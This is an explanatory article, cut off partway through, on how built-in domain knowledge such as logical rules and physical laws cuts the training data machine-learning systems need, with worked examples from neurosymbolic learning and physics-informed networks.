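# How built-in domain knowledge reduces the training data a learning system needs

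## What it means to replace data with knowledge

Machine-learning systems learn a task from examples. People often know something about the task beforehand, such as a rule of arithmetic, a law of physics, or the fact that a rotated photograph of a cell still shows the same cell. If a designer builds that knowledge into the system, the system doesn't have to learn it from examples and may need fewer of them. This matters most where examples are scarce or expensive.

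A small standard test uses handwritten digits. In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) trained systems on pairs of images from MNIST, a public collection with 60,000 training images. Each pair came with the sum of its two digits, but nothing identified the individual digits. The sum is the label, meaning the correct answer attached to a training example, usually by a person, an instrument or a simulation that takes a lot of computation.

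An ordinary neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the outputs match the labels. It treats the 19 possible sums of two digits as unrelated categories, so it has to learn from examples that a 3 beside a 5 belongs in the same category as a 1 beside a 7, although the pictures look nothing alike. There are 100 such ordered pairs to sort. DeepProbLog contains the rule of addition, so its network only has to read one digit at a time, with ten possible outcomes. Training raises the total probability of the digit pairs that fit the labelled sum. The digits here are concepts, which are intermediate symbols that a network predicts and a rule then uses.

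A single sum rarely identifies both digits. Nine ordered pairs add up to 8, and only the sums 0 and 18 have just one possible pair. The addition rule compensates by linking examples, so that a 3 in a pair labelled 8 and a 3 in a pair labelled 12 both provide evidence of what a 3 looks like. With 3,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog reached 92.2% accuracy and the ordinary network 78.3%. The digit reader also worked on sums of two-digit numbers, where it scored 93.4% with no further training. An ordinary network trained on 15,000 examples of that harder task scored 60.9%.

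The addition rule is a domain model, an explicit description of how a task works, such as a set of rules, an equation, a symmetry or a list of permitted actions. It imposes a constraint, a logical or numerical condition that correct outputs are known to satisfy. Here, the two digits must add up to the label. The rule also shrinks the hypothesis class, the set of input-to-output functions among which a learner chooses. The ordinary network can represent a function that outputs 8 for two pictures and 11 when they are swapped, but DeepProbLog cannot, because it uses the same reader for both positions. With fewer wrong functions that could fit the data by chance, a learner will often have a lower sample complexity, which is the number of training examples it needs to reach a stated error with a stated confidence.

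### Why some prior assumption is unavoidable

Every learner makes predictions that go beyond its data, and the data cannot justify them. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds and found none of them tasty. There are four possible ways to label the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, it is entirely right in one of the four cases, half right in two and entirely wrong in one. Averaged over the four, its error is one half, the same as a coin toss.

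Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, gave the general result that became known as a no-free-lunch theorem. For any two learning algorithms, the number of possible targets on which the first does better on unseen cases equals the number on which the second does better. This holds even if one algorithm uses cross-validation to pick the method that best predicts held-out data and the other deliberately picks the method that predicts it worst. The equality applies to counts of right and wrong answers. Under squared error, some algorithms have an advantage from the start, as Wolpert (1995) noted in a working paper.

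Suppose the learner in the oatmeal example is also told that colour doesn't affect taste. The hypothesis class shrinks from 256 possible labellings to 16. Each of the two untried kinds differs only in colour from one the learner has tried, so it can now label both. Four well-chosen bowls would have been enough to label every kind, instead of eight. But if colour does affect taste, the learner may label the last two kinds wrongly, and the six bowls would not reveal the error.

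Researchers dispute how much this proves about the need for domain knowledge. The theorem gives every conceivable labelling equal weight, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. In practice, an algorithm's success depends on how well it matches the targets that actually occur, which *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses as an inner product between two vectors. A very general assumption could provide that match. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue for one universal preference for simple patterns, and against the common use of the theorems as proof that algorithms need domain-specific knowledge.

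Experiments give that position some support. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reshaped tables about advertising clicks and airline delays into pictures and trained image-recognition networks on them. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the networks generalised well enough for a mathematical guarantee to account for most of their performance. Language models, even untrained ones, also favoured number sequences with short descriptions. These results are good evidence against the view that each problem needs its own specialised learner, but they don't settle how many examples a general learner needs. On the digit task, the ordinary network needed many examples to learn addition, reaching 93.5% accuracy with 30,000 pairs but only 23.6% with 300.

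### Explicit and implicit knowledge

A preference for simplicity is a kind of knowledge, but it is implicit. In *Informed Machine Learning*, von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019) use "informed" only for systems that have a second source of information which exists before training, is separate from the data and is added to the system explicitly. Their survey includes logic rules, equations, simulation results and invariances (changes to the input that do not affect the answer). In *A Review of Some Techniques for Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge*, Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues (2021) find no accepted definition of domain knowledge in the literature and, for practical purposes, define it as problem-specific information that can change the input data, the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) or the model itself.

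The line between explicit rules and assumptions built into a model's design is not sharp. A convolutional network, the usual design for images, applies the same small filters all over a picture, which encodes the assumption that useful patterns can appear anywhere. The network's designers knew this about images, but someone who uses an existing network never states it. One practical difference is that a person can read an explicit rule, delete it and measure the effect.

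A model pretrained on a large general dataset may need few examples of a new task because it has already learned from millions of others. That knowledge came from data, so the size of the saving depends partly on whether the pretraining data is counted. A fair test of explicit knowledge therefore compares systems with and without it, keeping their architecture and pretraining the same as far as possible. The digit experiment came close to this. Both systems used convolutional layers of the same design and neither was pretrained, so most of the difference between them can be attributed to the rule.

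### Measuring a data saving

The data saving is the number of training examples needed without the knowledge divided by the number needed with it, for the same accuracy on the same test. Measuring it takes two learning curves, one with the knowledge and one without. A learning curve plots accuracy on new cases against the number of training examples, preferably averaged over many training sets of each size. The two numbers to divide are the points where each curve reaches a chosen accuracy. The numbers in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

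| Training examples (invented) | Accuracy without the rule (invented) | Accuracy with the rule (invented) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 78% | 26 |
| 200 | 61% | 85% | 24 |
| 400 | 70% | 90% | 20 |
| 800 | 78% | 93% | 15 |
| 1,600 | 85% | 95% | 10 |
| 3,200 | 90% | 96% | 6 |
| 6,400 | 93% | 97% | 4 |

To reach 90% accuracy, the system without the rule needs 3,200 examples and the system with it needs 400, a data saving of a factor of eight. The saving is the same at 78%, 85% and 93%, but the accuracy gap shrinks from 26 points to 4 as the dataset grows. An experimenter who tested at only one dataset size would therefore report a huge improvement at 100 examples or a minor one at 6,400, even though the saving is the same. Calculating the saving from the gap requires the slope of the accuracy curves, which can't be measured at a single dataset size. At 95%, the table shows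 only that the saving is more than a factor of four, because the system without the rule never reaches that accuracy.

Real results are rarely this tidy. Manhaeve and colleagues tested three sizes:

| Labelled pairs | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |

The rule cuts the number of training pairs needed by a factor of roughly five to eight. DeepProbLog, which has the rule, reaches 92.2% accuracy with 3,000 pairs. By interpolation on a logarithmic scale, the ordinary network would need about 25,000 pairs to match that, roughly eight times as many. The ordinary network reaches 93.5% with 30,000 pairs, and DeepProbLog would need about 5,400 to match it, between a sixth and a fifth as many. These estimates are rough because the measured points are widely spaced. A ratio at 300 pairs would mean little, because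 DeepProbLog's accuracy there has a spread of plus or minus 25 points.

Estimates of how much data is saved depend on how the learning curves are produced and what shape they take. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, recommend tuning a learner's settings afresh at every dataset size, since settings that suit 30,000 examples may work badly at 300. They also review a comparison on 36 datasets in which the curves of a simple and a more flexible method crossed in 15 cases, with the simple method ahead on small samples and the flexible one ahead on large samples. Built-in knowledge can behave like the simple method, so it may save data at a modest target but require more at a demanding one. Curves also don't always rise. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, found significant departures from steady improvement with diminishing returns in about 14% of their curves,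 which came from datasets in table form. For one basic type of neural network, the share was 28%. A curve that dips can cross the target more than once, and then the saving depends on which crossing one counts.

### What exactly is saved

"Examples" can mean several things, including labels and raw observations. In the digit task, each label covers two images. *DeepProofLog* (2025), a more recent system tested on the same task, uses each image once, so 60,000 images yield 30,000 labelled pairs, or 15,000 labelled sums when the numbers have two digits. Pairing the images halves the number of labels but leaves the number of images unchanged. In both studies, the researchers computed the sums from digit labels that MNIST already had. This is a reasonable way to simulate a saving in annotation in an experiment, but it did not reduce the annotation work actually done.

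Robot training data is usually counted in demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a task being performed. Each demonstration contains many camera frames and motor commands, so the same dataset can look small when counted in demonstrations and large when counted in frames. A robot that needs fewer demonstrations may still need long practice by trial and error, and those attempts are observations too.

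Built-in knowledge can increase computation even as it reduces the training data needed, so a reduction in labels is not enough to show that a rule saved money or time. In the digit task, DeepProbLog spent about 0.01 seconds per example preparing the logic and 0.002 seconds evaluating the network and the resulting formula. In a simplified poker task, these steps took 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. Storing and reusing the prepared logic avoids much of this computation, since the digit task has only 19 distinct questions, one per sum.

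### Knowledge-based neural networks

The idea predates deep learning by decades. Weather forecasters have combined physical models with measurements since the 1950s, as von Rueden and colleagues recount. Artificial intelligence research relied mainly on hand-written symbolic rules until the 1980s. When neural networks gained ground in the 1990s, some researchers tried to keep the rules and train them. The best-known result is KBANN, which Towell and Shavlik tested on two DNA analysis problems in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994).

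KBANN turns each rule into a unit of a network. Each condition that must hold gets a connection of weight ω, and each condition that must not hold gets one of weight −ω. The unit's threshold is (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of conditions that must hold. Towell and Shavlik used ω = 4, so the rule "A if B, C and D, and not E" has a threshold of 10. When B, C and D are present and E is absent, the total is 12 and the unit switches on. If B, C or D is missing, or E is present, the total is at most 8 and the unit stays off. The network therefore reproduces the rules before training. KBANN then adds connections of near-zero weight to inputs that the rules ignore, and ordinary training adjusts the whole network.

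One problem was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes, in sequences of 57 letters. A colleague drew the rules from the biological literature. They required particular letter patterns about 10 and 35 positions before the start of the gene, and other patterns related to the molecule's shape. On their own, the rules recognised none of the 53 promoters in the dataset, but they gave KBANN a valuable starting point. With few training examples, its error was about 20 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's. KBANN came within five points of its final error after about 15 examples, while the ordinary network needed more than 50 to approach its own.

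Those two counts refer to different targets, so their ratio is not a data saving, but the results allow a rough estimate of one. With all 80 training examples, KBANN was about four points better than the ordinary network, so after 15 examples it was already within about a point of the ordinary network's best result. The data saving at that level is a factor of between three and five. The test sets held only 26 sequences, so four points correspond to one sequence, although Towell and Shavlik averaged over many repetitions.

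The second problem was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out superfluous DNA during protein production. KBANN again began about 20 points ahead, and it came close to its final error with about a third of the examples. But with the largest training set it finished two points behind the ordinary network, so there was no saving in examples to measure at the ordinary network's best accuracy. Towell and Shavlik suggested that the rules either were too sparse to help much or kept the network close to an inferior solution.

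They also deliberately damaged the promoter rules. KBANN still did better than the ordinary network when they added one irrelevant condition for every two original ones, but it did worse when they reversed 30% of the conditions. It also lost its advantage when they kept the wiring but randomised the weights, so the benefit did not come from the network's shape alone. Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues (2021) also judge, in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks*, that KBANN could refine the rules it started with but not discover new ones.

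### Which studies bear on the question

Tests like these, which change the knowledge but keep the learner and the data fixed, are the most direct evidence that knowledge reduced the amount of data needed. However, they cover only two DNA problems and a digit puzzle. Theorems are more general because they can show that a smaller hypothesis class needs fewer examples on every problem that meets their assumptions. But Viering and Loog caution that the standard bounds describe the worst possible data distribution, and a learner may improve much faster on an actual problem. The ratio of two such bounds may therefore differ from the observed saving.

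Comparisons of complete systems, common in robotics, are closer to practice, but they usually change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change produced the result. Scaling studies use the same two designs across a wide range of dataset sizes, so they are well suited to testing whether an early advantage lasts, as on promoters, or reverses, as on splice junctions. Reviews show how widely researchers have reported gains, though failures may go unpublished. Deployed systems provide evidence about cost and reliability that benchmarks don't, but few operators also run a version without the knowledge, so there is usually no second learning curve for comparison.

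## How logical rules become a training signal

After each batch of examples, a neural network's training program calculates how the loss would change if each adjustable number in the network moved slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient, which the program uses to adjust all the numbers in the direction that reduces the loss. A logical rule such as "these two digits add up to 8" doesn't supply a gradient, because it is either satisfied or not. If the network reads the digits as 3 and 6, the rule shows that at least one reading is wrong, but not which one.

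Neurosymbolic learning combines a neural network that predicts concepts with explicit rules for reasoning about them. To train the network with a rule, a designer can add a penalty that grows as the network's output departs from the rule, or feed the network's predictions into a reasoning program. The designer can also use the rule to fill in missing concept labels, or build the output layer so that the network's output always satisfies the rule.

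### The common objective

Penalties and reasoning layers usually rest on the same calculation. The network's outputs imply a probability for every possible assignment of concepts. The training program adds up the probabilities of all the assignments that satisfy the rules and the observed answer, and takes minus the logarithm of the total:

loss = −log Σ p(c | x), summed over every c for which c and y together satisfy K

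Here x is the input, c is a complete assignment of concepts (such as "3 and 5"), y is the label and K is the set of rules. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses essentially this formula for both kinds of method. The loss is zero when all the probability lies on assignments that fit, and it grows without limit as the total probability of those assignments approaches zero. If only one assignment fits, the sum has a single term and the loss is the same as in ordinary supervised training. A rule combined with an answer therefore works like a label that allows several alternatives.

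Suppose the only digits are 0, 1 and 2, and a network receives two images labeled with the sum of their digits, which is 1. It gives the three digits probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the first image, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the second. The most likely pair is (0, 0), which is wrong. Only two pairs fit the label. The pair (0, 1) has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and (1, 0) has probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The total is 0.39, so the loss is −log 0.39, or about 0.94.

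Dividing each pair's probability by the total gives (0, 1) a weight of 0.62 and (1, 0) a weight of 0.38. These weights give each image a soft label, which spreads its weight over several digits.

| | Digit 0 | Digit 1 | Digit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image, network's probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| First image, soft label | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Second image, network's probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
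| Second image, soft label | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0 |

The network computes a raw score for each digit, then converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score is the network's probability minus the soft label, just as it would be if a person had supplied that label. Training therefore lowers the score for digit 2 in both images, since no pair containing a 2 can add up to 1. In the second image, it also raises the score for digit 1 and lowers the score for digit 0. One gradient step of size 1, applied directly to the scores, raises the probability of the correct sum from 0.39 to 0.42.

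The soft label comes partly from the network's own predictions, so the network needs other examples to determine which image shows the 0. Once it has learned to recognise zeros from pairs labelled 0, it can find the 0 in a pair labelled 1 and infer that the other image is a 1. *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He and Li, 2025) describes this chain of inferences and notes that it requires the network to group images of the same digit together. The rules must also allow only one consistent interpretation of the concepts, which they don't in some tasks.

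### A penalty for breaking the rule

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) applies the objective to the outputs of an ordinary network. If each output is switched on or off at random, with the probability that the network gives it, there is some chance that the result satisfies the constraint. The semantic loss is minus the logarithm of that chance. Training minimises the usual loss plus the semantic loss multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses.

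A constraint can concern only the network's outputs, in which case the penalty needs no label. For example, suppose a classifier has three classes, exactly one of which is true for any image. Its outputs for an unlabelled image are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which we treat as independent probabilities. The probability that only the first class is true is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504. For the second it is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054, and for the third 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.582, and the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, is about 0.54.

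The soft label for this image is 0.87, 0.09 and 0.04, so training makes the network more confident in the class it already rated most likely. Outputs of one third each satisfy the rule with probability 0.44, while outputs of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 satisfy it with probability 0.96. The penalty therefore pushes the network towards a confident prediction on every unlabelled image, which moves the boundary between classes away from regions where images are dense.

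This helps only if the network's initial preferences are mostly right, and Xu and colleagues warn that the method depends on the quality of the underlying model. In their test with 100 labelled digits and about 50,000 unlabelled ones, the penalty raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. Most of that gain seems to come from pushing the network towards confident outputs, because a simpler term that rewards only confidence reached 96.3%. The network can also become confident too early. Self-training, which turned every guess above 95% probability into a label, scored 72.6%, worse than ignoring the unlabelled images.

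More complicated constraints carry more information. Xu and colleagues trained a network to find shortest paths in a small grid, with a penalty for violating the constraint that the chosen edges form a valid path between the two endpoints. The penalty raised the share of outputs that were valid paths from 7% to 70%, and the share that matched the whole correct path from 6% to 29%. Accuracy on individual edges fell slightly, from 86% to 83%, because the penalty makes the network choose edges that go together. Three in ten outputs still broke the rule, because the penalty only discourages violations during training and nothing enforces the rule when the network makes predictions.

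### An exact reasoning layer

DeepProbLog, the system from the digit-addition experiment, still uses the rule when it makes predictions. In *DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) started from an existing language for reasoning with uncertain facts and let neural networks supply some of the probabilities. The addition rule takes one line of code, as Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026) show in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, a comparison of three such systems.

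Given a question such as "do these two images add up to 8?", the system works in four steps:

1. It collects every instance of the rules that bears on the question and runs the network on the images involved.
2. It rewrites these instances as a single logical formula, which states when the answer is true.
3. It compiles the formula into a circuit, a diagram of "and" and "or" operations arranged so that arithmetic on probabilities gives the right result.
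4. It feeds the network's probabilities in at the bottom of the circuit, multiplying at each "and" and adding at each "or".

The third step matters because the probabilities of overlapping events do not simply add. Manhaeve and colleagues illustrate the method with a game in which a player flips two coins and draws a ball from an urn. The player wins if either coin shows heads or the ball is red. A network estimates from pictures of the coins that the probability of heads is 0.9 for the first and 0.2 for the second, and the ball is red with probability 0.5. Adding the three numbers would give 1.6, but a probability cannot exceed 1. A suitable circuit splits the wins into three cases that cannot overlap: the first coin shows heads (0.9), the first shows tails and the second shows heads (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), or both show tails and the ball is red (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04). These add up to 0.96.

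The same pass through the circuit also computes the gradient. Each node carries both a probability and its rates of change, which combine by the usual rules for differentiating sums and products. The rate for the first coin is 0.4, because the player is certain to win if it shows heads and still wins with probability 0.6 if it shows tails. The rate for the second coin is only 0.05, because the first has very probably decided the game. A training example labelled "win" therefore corrects the network's reading of the first picture eight times as strongly as its reading of the second. The circuit passes these rates to the network, and standard training uses them to adjust the network's weights.

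The rules can be incomplete. Manhaeve and colleagues gave the system a sorting program without the step that decides whether to swap two neighbouring numbers, and a network learned that decision from examples of sorted lists. After training on lists of two numbers, it sorted lists of 64 without error. But training time rose quickly with the length of the training lists, from 11 seconds for two numbers to 245 seconds for six.

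### Training on the likeliest explanation

Abductive learning works backwards from the answer. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to its possible explanations, as when a mechanic lists the faults that could cause a noise. In *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2018) proposed the method for reasoning programs that have no gradient. When the network's symbols contradict the rules, the reasoner finds and replaces the faulty ones.

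In the example with a sum of 1, the network classifies both images as 0, and the reasoner computes their sum as 0. The reasoner then lists the pairs that add up to 1, (0, 1) and (1, 0), and looks for the one closest to the network's reading. Both pairs change one digit, so it selects the more probable one, (0, 1), to which the network assigns a probability of 0.24, compared with 0.15 for (1, 0). The network then trains on (0, 1) as if a person had labelled both images.

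With this method, the reasoner can be any program that lists or searches for explanations. It doesn't have to be differentiable or add up probabilities over all the candidates. The disadvantage is that the selected pair takes all the weight. If the images show a 1 and a 0, both new labels are wrong. One step of size one on the scores then raises the odds in favour of the wrong pair from 1.6:1 to nearly 10:1, while the same step with the soft labels raises them to about 2:1. The soft labels also favour the network's current prediction, but other examples can correct it much more easily.

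Longer numbers make a wrong choice more likely. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two two-digit numbers that add up to 86. There are 87 such pairs, from 0 + 86 to 86 + 0, and only one matches the images. Early in training, the network ranks these pairs almost at random, so most selections are wrong, and the next round of training reinforces the errors.

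In principle, the soft and hard approaches have the same goal. He and Li prove that any network that minimises either objective also minimises how often its concepts contradict the answers. But training may never reach that minimum, and Marconato and colleagues report that abductive learning is more prone to getting stuck at poor solutions.

### Output layers that cannot break the rule

In *MultiplexNet*, Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2021) build the constraint into the network's last layer. They first rewrite the rules as a list of alternatives, each a set of conditions that must all hold. Each alternative has its own formula for converting the network's raw output into a value that meets those conditions.

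A rule might require a number x to be at least 2 or at most −2. Let z be the raw output, which can be any number, and let g be a function that is never negative, such as log(1 + eᶻ). One branch outputs g(z) + 2, which is always at least 2, and the other outputs −g(−z) − 2, which is always at most −2. With this choice of g, z = 0 gives about 2.69 and −2.69. Similar formulas can keep a number between two limits or make one output larger than another.

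The training data doesn't label the right branch for each example, so the network includes a hidden selector that assigns a probability to each branch. Training scores every branch against the data and weights the scores by these probabilities, so the selector learns to favour the branches that fit. Since every branch satisfies the rule, the output does too, even when the selector favours the wrong branch.

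The method guarantees only that an output satisfies the rule. When the true value is −2.69, an output of 2.69 satisfies the rule but is still a large error. Unlike semantic loss in its original form, the method can handle arithmetic conditions on real numbers, but its list of alternatives can become very long. Ten conditions of the form "A or B" that must all hold expand into as many as 1,024 alternatives, each with its own branch.

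This kind of output layer can save data because the network doesn't have to learn which values are allowed. In a test on artificial data, Hoernle and colleagues gave the network the rectangular regions that could contain points, and it learned the distribution faster than networks trained with penalties. It still had to learn how the points were spread within those regions, because parts of the regions were empty.

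### The cost of adding up every explanation

The sum in the common objective is a weighted model count. In logic, a model of a formula is an assignment that makes the formula true, and the weights here are the network's probabilities. Computing such a sum exactly is #P-hard, so it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula. No known method does that quickly in every case.

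Training needs only the gradient, but Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) prove in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* that computing it is no easier than counting. The gradient for a yes-or-no concept is the count with the concept true minus the count with it false (1 − 0.6 for the first coin), so a fast method for the gradient would also give a fast method for counting. Even an approximation that guarantees a small relative error with high probability is NP-hard, so a fast one would also solve a large family of search problems for which decades of research have found no efficient method.

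These results describe the worst case. Some rules have small circuits, and once a circuit is built, evaluating it takes time proportional to its size. The rules of Sudoku do not appear to have a small circuit. A standard board has 9⁸¹ possible fillings, of which about 6.67 × 10²¹ are valid, and *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) reports that no existing exact compiler can handle the full set of rules.

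The way a programmer writes the rule also affects how large a problem the system can handle. In tests reported in *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), DeepProbLog learned to add two-digit numbers but ran out of time on three-digit ones. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* found that exact circuits handled many more digits well when they processed addition column by column, passing a carry from each column to the next. The knowledge was the same, but the carries let the circuit reuse work instead of treating each pair of numbers separately.

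### How approximations mislead training

#### Sampling

One can estimate the sum with little computation by drawing random assignments according to the network's probabilities and counting how many satisfy the rules. This works badly at the start of training. Maene and colleagues use the example of two four-digit numbers that add up to 3,916. An untrained network gives all digits roughly equal probability, and only 3,917 of the 100 million possible pairs add up to that number. Finding one takes about 25,500 draws on average, and a batch that contains none provides no information about how to adjust the network.

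Maene and colleagues trained a network on four-digit addition with exact gradients and compared them with sampled gradients during training. The sampled gradients were useless for about the first 700 steps, then became accurate because the network could by then read most digits, which is much of what it was supposed to learn from the rule. They also prove that, in the worst case, the network must get nearly all the concepts right before sampling works. Their alternative draws only from assignments that satisfy the rules, which avoids batches with no valid assignments but requires repeated calls to a logic solver.

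#### Fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces logical operations with arithmetic. In a common version, "and" multiplies two values, "not" subtracts a value from 1, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. The calculation is fast, but it treats the parts of a rule as independent even when they share concepts.

A rule's fuzzy value then depends on how the rule is written. For the earlier outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the exact probability of "exactly one class is true" is 0.582. The fuzzy value is 0.61 if the rule is written as "at least one is true, and no two are true together", but 0.54 if it is written as "only the first, or only the second, or only the third". Semantic loss gives logically equivalent rules the same penalty. Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of this rule on unlabelled images, using a different kind of fuzzy arithmetic.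 One version always had a value of 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of that, so neither gave the network a useful training signal.

However, an inaccurate probability can still give a useful gradient. In *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?*, methods that treated parts of the rules as independent gave wildly wrong estimates of the number of valid Sudoku boards, in some cases close to zero. Networks trained with such a method still recognised close to 99% of the digits in Sudoku puzzles. They did much worse on addition and multiplication of long numbers, where nearly half of the training runs failed.

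The researchers hypothesize that the fuzzy method has trouble with addition because of the carries. To add 27 and 15, one writes 2 in the units column and carries 1 into the tens. The fuzzy method treats the columns separately, so it can use a carry of 1 in the units column and a carry of 0 in the tens. It then allows 3 and 1 as tens digits that make 4, although the carry rules them out. Sudoku has no such hidden quantities, because each rule compares two visible digits directly. Two tasks with the same images support the hypothesis. The fuzzy method worked well for learning to tell whether all the objects in a scene differ, but not for learning to count the different kinds of object, which requires a running total.

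#### Keeping only the best explanations

Another shortcut keeps only the most probable assignments. Scallop, a system similar to DeepProbLog, can keep a fixed number of them. With a limit of one, this is much like abductive learning. The shortcut is accurate when a few assignments hold most of the probability, which is rarely true at the start of training. On sums of two-digit numbers, Valentin and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 83% for Scallop with a limit and 91% for exact reasoning. Scallop's results also varied by about 20 points between runs.

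### Pruning the candidates

Several recent methods are designed to shrink the set of assignments before or during the calculation. DPNL does this using only the rules. It assigns values to concepts one at a time and uses a program to check whether the partial assignment already determines the answer. In the example with a sum of 1, a 2 in the first image rules out the label, so DPNL discards all three pairs that begin with 2 without assigning a value to the second image.

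Each decision also narrows the range that must contain the exact probability. Discarding the pairs that begin with 2 lowers the upper limit from 1 to 0.9. Accepting (0, 1) raises the lower limit from 0 to 0.24, and rejecting (0, 0) and (0, 2) brings the upper limit down to 0.54. The search can stop there and use the midpoint, with an error of at most 0.15, or continue until it reaches the exact value, 0.39.

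On sums of four-digit numbers, the exact version of DPNL reached 83% accuracy and took about six seconds of reasoning per training example. A version that stopped at a time limit took 0.27 seconds and was about as accurate. The length of the limit mattered on small Sudoku puzzles, where accuracy was little better than chance with 0.06 seconds per example but rose to 88% with 0.08 seconds. A-NeSI, which trains another neural network to imitate the reasoning, needed only about 0.03 seconds on the four-digit sums but reached at most 66% in the same short training. Its developers had reported about 93% after much longer training, so this comparison concerns how quickly the methods learn rather than their eventual accuracy.

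Comparing similar images can rule out more readings. *On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space* (Naik, Tsamoura and colleagues, 2026) starts from a pair of digits labelled with their sum, 8, which has nine possible readings. If the first image closely resembles one from a pair labelled 2, and both images show the same digit, that digit can only be 0, 1 or 2, so only three of the nine readings remain.

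If the same image is also wrongly matched to one in a pair labelled 16, where every digit is at least 7, no possible digit is left. The method, CLIPPER, therefore chooses which resemblances to trust by solving an optimisation problem that removes as many candidates as possible but leaves at least one for every example. It improved accuracy with all three systems that Naik and colleagues tried, by up to 53%. CLIPPER can still discard the right candidate, a risk that DPNL avoids because it discards only what the rules exclude.

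Hu and colleagues reduce the number of candidate readings by introducing the rules in stages. Their program groups rules that depend on one another and starts with the simpler groups. For addition, training might begin with examples that contain only zeros and ones, then add two more digits at a time. Limiting four images to two possible digits instead of ten cuts the possible readings from up to 10,000 to at most 16. Introducing rules in stages made abductive learning faster, more stable and more accurate on addition, chess and legal judgment tasks.

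However, the schedule requires some information about the concepts, which the answers alone don't always provide. For example, a pair of digits labelled 2 could be two 1s, which would suit the first stage, or a 0 and a 2, which would not. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that digits from earlier stages stop adding to the uncertainty once the network recognises them better than chance. That assumption is generous when the network still misreads many of them.

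Finding even a short list of candidates can take a long time. *A Smooth Transition Between Induction and Deduction* (2025) attributes the slowness of abductive learning mainly to the number of times the reasoner must try different values for the symbols. Its method reduces the number of attempts by using probabilities to guide them.

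## How physical laws and symmetries restrict what a model can learn

Physical laws mostly concern quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature or speed, and limit how they can change, whereas the rule of addition limits which digits can appear together. As with logical rules, a designer can add a physical law to the loss as a penalty or build it into the model so that no prediction can break it.

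### Two readings of a cooling cup

A cup of coffee at 80 degrees Celsius cools to 42.1 degrees after 10 minutes in a room at 20 degrees. A learner that draws a straight line through the coffee's two temperatures finds a cooling rate of 3.79 degrees a minute and predicts 4.2 degrees at 20 minutes, far colder than the room.

Newton's law of cooling states that an object cools at a rate proportional to how much warmer it is than its surroundings:

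dT/dt = −k(T − 20)

Here T is the temperature, t is the time in minutes and k is an unknown constant. Every solution that starts at 80 degrees has the form T(t) = 20 + 60e^(−kt). In the first 10 minutes, the difference between the cup's temperature and the room's fell from 60 degrees to 22.1, a factor of 0.368, so k = 0.1 per minute. The difference shrinks by the same factor in the next 10 minutes, to 8.1 degrees, so the law predicts 28.1 degrees at 20 minutes.

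When the room temperature is known, Newton's law of cooling has only two unknowns, the starting temperature and the cooling constant, so two readings are enough. If the room temperature were also unknown, the learner would need a third. A reading of 28.1 degrees at 20 minutes would put the room at 19.9 degrees, but a reading half a degree higher would put it at 21.1. Supplying the room temperature therefore saves at least one measurement, and more if the thermometer is noisy.

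### The physics residual

Most physical equations have no solution that one can write down so easily. A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, uses the equation itself in training. The physics residual is the amount by which a model's prediction fails to satisfy a known equation. If the network predicts the temperature T_θ(t), where θ stands for its adjustable numbers, the residual for the cup is:

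r(t) = dT_θ/dt + k(T_θ − 20)

The straight line fits both readings perfectly, so an ordinary loss gives training no reason to change it. With k = 0.1, however, its residual is 2.2 degrees per minute at the start, −1.6 at 10 minutes and −5.4 at 20 minutes. Newton's curve has a residual of zero throughout. A PINN's loss combines both kinds of error:

loss = (1/N) Σ (T_θ(t_j) − reading_j)² + λ (1/M) Σ r(t_i)²

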